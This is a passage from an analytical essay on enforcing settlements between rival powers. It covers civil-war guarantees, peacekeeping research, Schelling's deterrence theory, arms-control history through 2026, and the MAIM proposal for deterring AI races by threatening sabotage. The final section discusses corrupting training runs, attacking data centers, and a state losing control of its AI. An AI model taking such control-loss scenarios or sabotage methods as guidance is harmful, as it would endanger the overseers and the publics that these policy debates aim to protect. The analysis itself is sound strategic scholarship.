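The case of Chad also shows a problem with Walter's coding. Outside governments had promised troops who did not arrive in time, and Walter counted the war as having no guarantee. Yet she counted Haile Selassie's promise to the Sudanese rebels as a guarantee, although he sent no troops. If a promise counts as a guarantee only when the guarantor keeps it or nobody tests it, the perfect record of guaranteed settlements is partly a result of the definition.

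The five-year standard also matters because peace often fails later than that. Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) makes this point with the example of Sudan, where war resumed in 1983 after eleven years. Haile Selassie had lost his throne in 1974, so nobody was left to uphold his promise when Sudan's president, Jaafar Nimeiri, broke up the southern regional government and imposed Islamic law nationwide. Southern soldiers mutinied and formed the core of a new rebellion. The terms that had made a weak guarantee acceptable left the south able to fight again but did not deter the government from breaking them.

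Lebanon's 1976 settlement is an even more doubtful case. Heavy fighting returned within a few years, and historians usually date the end of the civil war to 1990. Syria, the guarantor, kept troops in the country until 2005 and pursued its own aims there, much as Louis XIV did on the Rhine. Walter concedes that when outside forces are this large, it is hard to tell a settlement the parties reached from one an outsider imposed.

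If Lebanon in 1976 counts as a failure, the guaranteed settlements succeeded five times out of six, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 57 tries. If Sudan also counts as a failure, they succeeded four times out of six, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 14 tries. The two settlements without guarantors pass the longer test, because neither pair of enemies went back to war with each other. The evidence still favors guarantees, but it no longer supports the claim that they always work.

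Walter's later research is more cautious. In 2002 she extended the analysis to all the civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. About half of these wars had formal talks, 62% of the talks produced a signed bargain, and the parties failed to carry out almost half of the bargains. Talks now "almost always" succeeded when an outsider stepped in either to enforce disarmament or only to verify it. Walter also gave more weight to power-sharing, concluding that enemies usually needed both an outside guarantee and specific political, military or territorial guarantees in the treaty itself. Mediation and territorial aims, which had seemed unimportant in 1997, helped the parties reach a bargain but did little to make them carry it out.

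### Peacekeeping since 1989

Before 1989, the United Nations rarely tried to keep peace between the two sides of a civil war. It then began to do so regularly, which soon gave researchers many more cases to study. Walter had asked whether enemies would sign a settlement and carry it out, but most later researchers studied how long peace lasted after the fighting stopped.

Fortna examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars that began after 1944. In a simple comparison, peacekeepers seem to make little difference, with war resuming in 42% of the cases without them and 39% of the cases with them. War resumed slightly more often where there was a UN mission than where there was no mission.

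Simply comparing wars with and without peacekeepers is misleading because peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. Peace is generally more stable after one side wins outright, and peacekeepers went to only 11% of those wars, compared with more than 60% of wars that ended in a treaty and more than 78% of those that ended in an informal truce. Fortna compares this to medicine, where sicker patients receive more treatment, so a crude count would make hospitals look dangerous. Among wars after 1989 with no clear winner, fighting resumed in eight of the 16 without UN peacekeepers and eight of the 23 with them.

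Fortna then used a statistical model to estimate the risk of war returning at each moment, given that peace had lasted until then. The model controlled for how the war ended, how long and deadly it was, whether it was an identity conflict, how rich the country was and several other conditions. After 1989, the presence of peacekeepers cut the risk by almost 70%. If half of a group of countries would return to war without peacekeepers, a constant reduction of that size would lower the share to about a fifth. When Fortna also credited missions for peace that lasted after they left, the estimated reduction rose to 84%.

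Small, lightly armed missions did surprisingly well in these estimates. While they were present, unarmed observers lowered the risk of war returning by about 81%, and traditional peacekeepers, who carry light weapons, lowered it by about 86%. Missions with a mandate to impose peace by force lowered it by only 43%, and over the whole period since 1945 war was, if anything, more likely to return when such missions were present. These results are hard to reconcile with Walter's advice in 1997 that observers without military backing would do little good. Fortna told Legatis (2011), in *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, that peacekeepers make a return to war less attractive and also ease each side's fears about what the other intends. Observers can ease those fears without weapons, which may explain their success.

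Observers and traditional peacekeepers may look effective because they need the warring parties' permission, which missions that impose peace often do not. Enemies who let observers in may already be more serious about peace, in ways that Fortna's model cannot measure. The samples are also small. Only eight cases in the data had an observer mission as their most extensive form of peacekeeping, and the estimates for the years after 1989 rest on about 50 cases. On the other hand, the data probably miss many ceasefires that collapsed within days when no peacekeepers were present, which would make peacekeeping look less useful than it is.

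Findings on outside guarantees also depend on which wars a study includes. Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild (2001) studied 38 negotiated settlements and found that outside security guarantees made them last substantially longer, as did territorial autonomy for threatened groups, a democratic past and a long war beforehand. Amitabh Dubey (2002) studied all civil wars, including those that one side had won, and found no significant benefit from peacekeeping.

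Caplan and Hoeffler help to reconcile these results in *Why peace endures* (2017). They followed 205 periods of peace after conflicts that ended between 1990 and 2013, including conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year. War returned in about half within twelve years. Across the whole group, the risk of renewed war was about 42% lower where a UN mission was present, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Walter later reached a similar result using data from the same source.

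Caplan and Hoeffler got different results when they looked at negotiated settlements separately. A settlement without UN peacekeepers was about 2.7 times as likely to break down at any given moment as peace after a military victory. A settlement with peacekeepers was 44% less likely to break down than peace after a victory. Missions with a mandate to disarm fighters and return them to civilian life cut the risk by 69%. Both findings fit Walter's theory well, since an outsider should matter most where two undefeated sides have to disarm. But only 34 of the 205 peace periods had a UN mission, and only 20 of those followed a settlement.

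In the same study, an average-sized contingent of UN police was associated with a 43% lower risk of war, and an average-sized contingent of troops with a 48% higher risk. These results are harder to interpret because the UN probably sends the most soldiers to the most dangerous places, and Caplan and Hoeffler warn that their method cannot correct for this. Disarmament can also move violence elsewhere. Gong and Cho, in *Timing Matters*, find that disarmament programs within UN missions make fighting between non-state armed groups more likely, although the increase is smaller when the programs start early.

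By 2020 the field had largely accepted that peacekeeping helps. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and urged scholars to ask how, when and why peacekeeping works instead of whether it does. They acknowledged that the statistical studies have well-known problems.

### When the guarantor leaves

A settlement that depends on an outsider may last only as long as the outsider stays. Walter's data include Vietnam and Laos, where American forces left after the agreements of 1973 and the fighting soon resumed. In a brief on the closure of peacekeeping operations, the Swedish government agency FBA notes that scholars have paid little attention to what happens to a country after a mission ends.

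*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng, 2025) compares places in Africa that received UN peacekeepers with places that did not, tracking fighting from 1994 to 2020 in squares about 55 kilometers wide. Fighting became less likely where peacekeepers were based, and the reduction lasted. Deaths also fell at first but rose in the long run as missions withdrew in stages. Satellite images of lights at night, a rough measure of economic activity, showed little sign of recovery. Zeng suggests that missions can calm an area without resolving the political and economic disputes behind the violence.

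However, withdrawals do not happen at random, so some of these places might have become more violent even if the peacekeepers had stayed. Mali is a recent example. ADF's *Analysts Warn Withdrawals Hurt Security* (2024) cites a report by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, which found that militant attacks rose and fighting with the army resumed after the UN began to withdraw in July 2023. But Mali's military government had told the mission to leave and was already preparing to fight.

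That sequence points to a weakness in most modern guarantees. Peacekeepers who need a government's consent can protect a minority from rebels or local militias, but they are a poor defense against the government. Unlike the emperor, who could not dismiss France and Sweden, the government can send peacekeepers home before it breaks the terms.

Outside guarantors are also becoming scarcer. De Coning, Hansen and colleagues note that the UN has authorized no new peacekeeping operation since 2014, because rivalry between the United States, China and Russia has deadlocked the Security Council. They add that several missions have left after host governments withdrew consent. Campbell and Cunningham count 52,486 UN peacekeeping personnel in 2025, down from 100,376 in 2016. According to the Global Protection Cluster's *Protection After UN Peacekeeping Mission Departures* (2025), political and budget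 pressures are forcing missions out of countries where violence against civilians is still high.

### Parties that have no outsider

Great powers are the least likely to find a guarantor. Fortna found that peacekeepers seldom go to countries with large armies. China and Russia have kept peacekeepers out, but so have India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines, which have no veto in the Security Council.

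Walter's theory suggests this may matter less than it first appears. Two great powers that settle can normally keep their armies, so, like the parties in Colombia and Yemen, they need not go through a period when they cannot defend themselves.

A treaty between great powers would be more like a civil-war settlement if it required them to surrender weapons or to merge their forces, or their most important AI projects, under one command. They would then need some substitute for an outside guarantor during the transition. The civil-war cases suggest that each side should keep forces that the other can see, and that both should delay as long as possible any step that would leave neither able to defend itself alone.

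A power can also lose the protection of its forces without giving them up. If AI let one power find and destroy another's missiles before they could be launched, the weaker power would be as exposed as a rebel army that had disarmed, even if both had obeyed their treaty. Keeping separate forces can substitute for an outside guarantor only while each side's forces can still do the other serious harm.

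Religious and ideological communities inside a larger state seldom have armed forces of their own. Two great powers might deter each other for decades while one of them suppressed a minority at home, and that minority would still need a protector outside its own government who was willing and able to act.

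## Mutual deterrence as a way of enforcing terms

Two powers that keep their own forces after a settlement can punish each other without help from an outsider. People usually think of mutual deterrence as a way for both to survive, but a settlement between value systems may also cover land, shares of resources, limits on weapons and the schools of a religious minority. A threat that prevents invasion may do little to enforce the terms that aren't about land.

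The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of deterrence in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and *The Art of Commitment* (1966), a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. Some threats are easy to believe because a country under attack would want to fight back anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that a country would rather not carry out, such as a threat to answer a small encroachment with massive retaliation. If such a threat fails to deter, carrying it out only adds to the threatening country's losses.

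### What the threat needs

A party can punish a breach only if it can see it and trace it to the culprit. Schelling advises attaching the penalty to visible acts, even ones that do no harm in themselves, such as carrying a weapon. The penalty has to be visible too. In 1950 the agency that ran American aid to Europe promised more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had punished anyone.

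The force behind the threat also has to survive a surprise attack. If one side could destroy the other's missiles in their silos, both would have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. The civil-war armies that Walter studied faced an extreme version of this problem when they disarmed. Nuclear powers reduce it by keeping some of their missiles on submarines, which are hard to find.

Proportion matters because people tend to disbelieve a threat that is far larger than the offense. Schelling argues that no threat is too large if the other side believes it, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. But he compares threatening nuclear war over a minor offense to threatening a long prison term for overtime parking, which a driver might find too awful to be real.

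The other side must also believe that the threatener would act. Schelling's methods for making a threat credible include staking one's reputation on it, signing a contract with a third party, and stationing a small force where it cannot retreat. The allied garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but an attack on it would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

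In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling illustrates credibility with a chemist from a Joseph Conrad novel who walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up. Communities that honor martyrdom may find such threats easy to make, and may be hard to deter for the same reason. Schelling thought that becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make in order to be believed.

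### How likely retaliation has to be

Forethought's example can show how strong the threat must be. Each party holds 5,000 units under the deal. Suppose one of them has pulled so far ahead that it is sure to gain all 10,000 if it breaks the terms. With probability *r*, however, the loser's surviving forces then strike back and cut the winner's holdings to 1,000.

For a party that values every unit equally, breaking the deal is worth 10,000(1 − *r*) + 1,000*r*, or 10,000 − 9,000*r*. Keeping it is worth 5,000, so this party keeps the deal when *r* is above about 0.56. For a party that values the base-10 logarithm of its holdings, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1,000 are worth 3, so breaking the deal is worth 4(1 − *r*) + 3*r*, or 4 − *r*. Keeping it is worth about 3.70, so this party keeps the deal when *r* is above about 0.30.

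The table repeats the calculation for milder and harsher retaliation.

| What retaliation leaves the winner | Chance needed to deter a party that values each unit equally | Chance needed to deter a party that values the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 units | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 units | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 units | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 100 units | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 1 unit | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Threatening more destructive retaliation works well against a party that values resources logarithmically, but it hardly helps against one that values each unit equally. Even if retaliation left the winner with a single unit, the second party would have to expect it about half the time to be deterred. To deter a movement that wants as much of the future as it can get, a rival should therefore make retaliation more likely rather than more destructive.

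That standard is hard to meet, because *r* is the chance that the forces survive multiplied by the chance that leaders order them to strike. If the forces would survive four times in five and the leaders would use them seven times in ten, *r* is 0.56, which is barely enough. The calculation assumes that the party that breaks the deal is certain to win. If it would win only three times in four and otherwise be left with one unit, an *r* of about 0.37 deters a party that values each unit equally, and a party that values the logarithm of its units keeps the deal even without a threat.

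### Breaches too small to punish

Few rivals would try to take everything at once. Schelling describes a child told to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems worth punishing. Strategists call this salami tactics. A country stops one convoy or flies over one stretch of border, calls it a mistake if anyone resists, and otherwise treats it as a precedent.

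Suppose a rival takes 100 units at a time from a party that holds 5,000, and the only possible response is a war that leaves each side with 1,000. After the first loss, the victim can keep 4,900 units or fight and be left with 1,000, so it gives way. The same reasoning applies to each further loss until the fortieth, when the victim has 1,000 units left and would be no worse off fighting.

A small chance that the victim will wildly overreact is enough to deter a small theft, because the thief has so little to gain. In one example, a 2.4% chance of all-out war would deter a rival that values every unit equally. Schelling suggests that a country with vague commitments may therefore benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable.

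The safer protection is a penalty about as large as the offense. If the victim can take 200 units from the rival while losing 50 itself, it has good reason to do so after the first slice, because the penalty may deter the other 39. Prussia used a penalty of this size in 1719, when it closed one Catholic church in response to the seizure of one Protestant nave. But the method needs a range of small penalties, and two powers with few ties may have little to take from each other short of war.

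### Making a rival hand something over

Schelling separates deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from what he calls compellence, which makes someone act. A country can deter a rival by laying a minefield and waiting, and the rival decides whether to enter it. To compel the rival, the country has to start doing harm and continue until the rival gives in. It also has to set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough.

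Enforcing a border mostly requires deterrence, but enforcing a division of future wealth requires compellence. In Forethought's example, the side that has pulled ahead must continue handing over resources it could keep. A threat of destruction is poorly suited to this because each late or short payment is one more small breach, and the injured side would have to start the war itself.

Compellence can work when the stronger side depends on the weaker one, or when the pressure builds slowly. In Schelling's example, French troops occupied part of northern Italy in June 1945 and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army until it left, and it did. France depended completely on those supplies. A country whose machines can make nearly everything it needs would be much harder to compel this way.

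### Threats that make no sense afterwards

Once a rival has broken the deal and won, retaliation gains the loser nothing. The winner could also offer the loser something, perhaps 500 units, not to launch its missiles. Schelling notes that both sides want to escape a threat once it has failed, and any escape route the rival can foresee weakens the threat from the start.

The usual way to make a threat of retaliation credible is to remove the choice of whether to carry it out. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" if the West sent tanks to defend Berlin, and his colleagues repeated the word. Schelling doubted that a responsible government should depend on such performances. Leaders can also delegate the decision to officers or, eventually, to automated systems.

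Every step that makes retaliation more certain after a real attack also makes it more likely after a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. A system that retaliated without human judgment would have been a more convincing deterrent but also more dangerous. Both sides can also commit themselves at the same time, each expecting the other to yield.

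Small risks add up over the life of a settlement. If the chance of an accidental war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. At 0.1% a year it is a little under 10%.

The risk of an accident also makes the deal itself less attractive. Suppose an accident would leave each side with 1,000 units, and that only holdings at the end of the century count. If the risk is 1% a year, the deal is worth about 2,460 units to a party that values each unit equally, and deterring that party from a sure win requires an *r* of about 0.84 instead of 0.56. If the risk is 0.1% a year, the required *r* is about 0.60. These figures assume that winning would end the risk of accidents, which a party tempted to break the deal may well believe.

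### The fortified towns of the French Protestants

France tried deterrence within a single kingdom. The Edict of Nantes, which King Henry IV signed in April 1598, ended more than thirty years of religious wars and gave the Calvinist Protestants, known as Huguenots, substantial rights in a mostly Catholic country. In separate documents, the king let them garrison about fifty fortified towns for eight years, partly at his own expense. The crown later extended the grant.

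The towns could make a war long and expensive for the king, but they could not threaten his rule. The Huguenots also held the towns by permission of the king, whom the towns were meant to deter. The first 22 years were mostly peaceful, though until 1610 the king was Henry, who had once been a Protestant.

In the 1620s Louis XIII dismantled the Huguenots' deterrent in stages. Montauban withstood his army in 1621, but a treaty the next year required the Huguenots to stop holding assemblies and to tear down their fortifications everywhere except that city and the port of La Rochelle. In 1626 La Rochelle agreed to keep no warships, in return for the demolition of a royal fort outside its walls "in reasonable time", but the fort was still standing when war resumed in 1627.

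La Rochelle surrendered in October 1628 after a siege of more than a year, which English fleets had failed to break. The following June the king brought 23,000 men against 2,300 defenders at Alès. The peace he then granted confirmed the Huguenots' freedom of worship but took away their remaining strongholds and their political rights. In October 1685 his son, Louis XIV, revoked the edict.

The edict lasted another 56 years after the Huguenots lost their towns, so losing the towns does not easily explain why they lost their settlement. Cardinal Richelieu, the king's chief minister, could have ended Protestant worship in 1629 but chose not to. Within two years he was paying Protestant Sweden to fight the Habsburgs. The Huguenots also stayed loyal during the revolts against the crown around 1650. The towns had probably caused some of the earlier trouble, because a king could not easily accept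 armed cities that rebelled and sought help from England.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the Edict of Nantes depended on the king's will after 1629. From the 1660s Louis XIV became less and less willing to uphold it. His officials read its terms narrowly and closed churches, and from 1681 they lodged soldiers in Protestant homes until the families converted. Louis justified revoking the edict in 1685 by claiming that it had become useless because most Protestants were now Catholics. The Huguenots had no way to punish the king for any of these steps, and no treaty gave foreign powers the right to intervene for them, as the Peace of Westphalia did for Protestants in Germany.

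Keeping their fortified towns might not have saved the Huguenots. Between 1621 and 1685 the royal army grew from a few tens of thousands of men to well over a hundred thousand, so walls that could hold out in 1621 would have been a much smaller obstacle by 1685. Losing this deterrent made it less risky for the king to revoke the Edict of Nantes, but he did so because his aims had changed.

### What the Cold War threat protected

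The United States and the Soviet Union each believed that its system should spread, and they never signed a general settlement. They accepted dividing lines, mostly where their armies had stopped in 1945, and those armies never fought an open war against each other. Nuclear deterrence surely helped, but both countries also remembered the Second World War, and neither wanted to annex the other.

Deterrence protected each side's control over its own bloc, including its control over people who rejected its ideology. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, the West did not intervene. Schelling explains that Hungary seemed not worth the risk because the Soviet Union was strong and likely to fight, even if Western governments did not believe a war would hurt them more than it hurt the Soviet Union.

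The threat of American retaliation was weakest against small or gradual moves. Schelling suspects that the planners of the Korean War expected their first move to be too small to provoke an American response. West Berlin was the constant worry, because the Soviets could take it in steps. *Credible Commitments* describes a hypothetical sequence in which border clashes give the Soviets a reason to send in a division, and the East Germans close the road to the city as an exercise of sovereignty, then offer to feed its residents.

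The Cuban missile crisis tested commitments made by both the Soviet Union and the United States. In September 1962 the Soviet Union declared that an attack on Cuba would start a war. When President Kennedy blockaded the island in October, the Soviets called it piracy and treated it as a quarrel between Washington and Cuba. Kennedy had also promised a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile from Cuba hit any country in the Americas, although his own defense policy called for responses in proportion to the attack. Schelling thought that carrying out this promise would probably have been irrational, but that the Soviets could not be sure it was a bluff.

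### The treaty against missile shields

By the late 1960s both countries were building interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. A shield can weaken deterrence, even though it seems harmless, because it reduces the damage that retaliation can do. In the table above, if a shield let the winner keep 4,000 units instead of 1,000, the chance of retaliation needed for deterrence would rise from 0.56 to 0.83. Shields are especially useful to the side that strikes first. A hundred interceptors could do little against a thousand missiles, but they might stop most of the fifty that survived a surprise attack.

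The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each side from defending its whole territory, or even laying the base for such a defense. Each side could protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area, and the United States chose to defend a silo field while the Soviet Union chose Moscow. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

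The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did some of the jobs of a sovereign without creating one. Each side monitored the other by its own means, mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it. A joint commission discussed doubtful cases but could not rule on them. Early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a national missile defense. This radar rule was the sort of visible and slightly arbitrary line that Schelling recommended.

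In 1983 the United States found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's radar rule. The United States stayed in the treaty, protested for years, and made the radar an obstacle to further arms agreements. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. By then Soviet leaders badly wanted better relations, so the penalty threatened something they valued.

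The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missiles from terrorists and smaller hostile states. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002 and broke ground on a missile-defense site in Alaska a few days later. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms treaty that had never taken effect.

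That was a mild penalty, and Russia was in a poor position to impose a heavier one. The treaty had lasted thirty years, and for most of that time each side feared an arms race it might lose. By 2001 the United States was much richer and stronger, and its planned missile defense was too small to stop Russia's full arsenal.

### Nuclear limits in 2026

Limits on offensive nuclear weapons outlasted the limits on missile defenses. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the agreements before New START with helping to shrink the world's nuclear arsenal by more than 80% from its Cold War peak. New START, the last of the treaties, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps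 these weapons.

The last years of New START showed that restraint can largely survive without much enforcement. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped exchanging data. American officials still judged that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead cap for parts of 2024. Both countries could load more warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers fairly quickly, so each knew that the other could answer a breach in kind. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that each country could nearly double its deployed arsenal by loading its missiles and bombers fully.

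Before New START expired, Russia offered to observe its limits for another year, and the United States never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Russia said afterwards it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. No inspectors check this, and the United States has made no matching promise.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon also wants smaller nuclear options, in proportion to the limited American stakes in regional crises. It may put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, an aim that has long driven arms races. Smaller options make a threat easier to believe, but they may also make it easier to start a nuclear war. The United States is also planning Golden Dome, a missile shield with weapons in space,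 and the Federation considers its more ambitious parts incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability.

China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear arsenal and has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut theirs first. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps toward limiting their arsenals. Putin said the summit's declaration would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from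 unprecedented summit* (2026).

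## Deterrence between powers that have advanced AI

Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but if AI might one day let a power disarm its rivals before they can respond, the rivals have a reason to act while that AI is still in development. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a proposal on this idea. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

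### Sabotage as a threat

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone had superintelligence could design new weapons faster than others could copy them, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully, so they would threaten to wreck its project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. Since every state's project is open to the same threat, every state has a reason to hold back.

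The main trigger for sabotage should be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. A lead of a few months could then quickly become overwhelming. The state running the project might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the original proposal also names sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as capabilities to watch.

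A state that detected such a project would escalate in stages, starting with hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Open cyberattacks would come next, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds attacks on the supply of AI chips, and suggests that the threat alone might lead states to police themselves. Starting with milder measures gives the other side several chances to stop and lets the attacker learn which methods work.

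To keep both sides' projects exposed, the proposal would have states announce their escalation ladders in advance, build data centers far from cities, open them to inspection, and avoid defenses heavy enough to alarm rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy to damage. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

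MAIM works by stopping the forbidden act, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program, whereas nuclear deterrence works by punishing it. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim doesn't know who did the damage, because a government that expects an unexplained failure to ruin its project has as much reason not to start as one that expects a declared attack.

### Seeing the project in time

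Sabotage can deter only if a rival would notice the project before it succeeded. MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably detect the step to fully automated research. AI already helps human researchers, and it may take over the rest of their work so gradually that there is no clear moment when research becomes fully automated. The step is also hard to distinguish from ordinary progress, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training, while a foreign spy agency would know less than they do.

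AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of progress that spies counting data centers could miss. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with far less money and hardware than leading American developers used, and senior US officials said its release in January 2025 surprised them. Conversely, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

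The two mistakes do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a government holds 5,000 units, as each side does under the deal in Forethought's example, and expects to keep only 1 if its rival secretly wins the race. Suppose also that attacking would certainly stop the rival's project, but the government would lose something to retaliation whether or not the project was dangerous. The table shows how likely a secret breakthrough must seem before the government would rather attack than wait.

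| Cost of attacking | Government that values each unit equally | Government that values the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 units | 20% | 3% |
| 2,500 units | 50% | 8% |
| 4,000 units | 80% | 19% |

The government that values the logarithm of its resources is easier to deter from seizing everything, but it is also far quicker to attack out of fear, because it would give up a great deal to avoid losing nearly all it has. Each side can also work out that the other might attack on slight evidence, which AI Frontiers warns gives both a reason to strike first.

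Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But a national blackout is a single event that everybody would notice, unlike the gradual automation of research.

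MIRI also finds the argument for inspection circular. The proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as data centers that plainly run consumer services, but it would then be using blackmail to get inspectors in.

### How much sabotage would cost

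In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, doubt that sabotage would be enough of a penalty. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses essentially as much by stopping its own program as by having a rival destroy it. If so, a state has little to lose by trying.

Suppose a state holds 5,000 units and would hold all 10,000 if its project succeeded. Sabotage stops the project nine times in ten but leaves the state with its 5,000. If the state values each unit equally, the attempt is worth 5,500 units on average, so the state goes ahead unless trying costs more than 500. If sabotage works only half the time, trying has to cost more than 2,500 to deter the state. Wasted investment and the expense of protecting the project cover part of that cost. A rival can make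 up the difference only by punishing the state as well as sabotaging the project.

There is little evidence about how well sabotage would work. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to one made before the damage. In role-playing exercises described by MIRI, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but never halted either. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild a data center, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites.

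Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if it only slowed a determined rival. A state that had to protect its project would have less to spend on research, and might choose safer methods if others had tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it hardened its sites and refused to talk, it would reveal its intentions while others could still respond. MIRI worries that if hidden sabotage only delays a project that might bring world dominance, the threat to respond depends on escalation to general war.

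### Attacks that provoke attacks

A country considering sabotage also has to consider how its rival might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, their threat to sabotage American projects would not be credible. The United States could make the threat even less credible by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centers and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clearly agreed rules.

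In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Announced escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the chance that a state attacks in a panic. That is a good answer to the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't settle whether announcing a right to sabotage would make attacks more common. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will come to accept sabotage as self-defense, but a government that did might also use it more readily on poor evidence.

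Two of the three RAND critiques instead favor making countries harder to hurt. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who develops AGI first.

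This advice seems to contradict MAIM, which would have states leave their AI projects exposed. A compromise may be possible, as in the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles but agreed to leave most of their cities undefended. Two AI powers might likewise protect what they need for retaliation and leave exposed what either would need to gain a decisive lead. This would be difficult if the same data center could serve both purposes.

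### From a race to a settlement

Hendrycks and his co-authors designed MAIM for a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say the aim is to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable system that they can verify. A settlement between value systems would have to last much longer and cover much more. Once both sides have very advanced AI, neither has an unfinished project for the other to sabotage, and a breach of the settlement may be a late transfer of resources or a ban on a minority's schools.

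Two parts of the idea could still be useful. The first is deliberate exposure. Forethought suggests that each party might want to keep a way to disable the other's capabilities, even if that leaves its own exposed, because a party would then need a much larger lead before breaking the deal made sense. But it thinks this balance could be too fragile, since a party might build up the decisive technology in secret.

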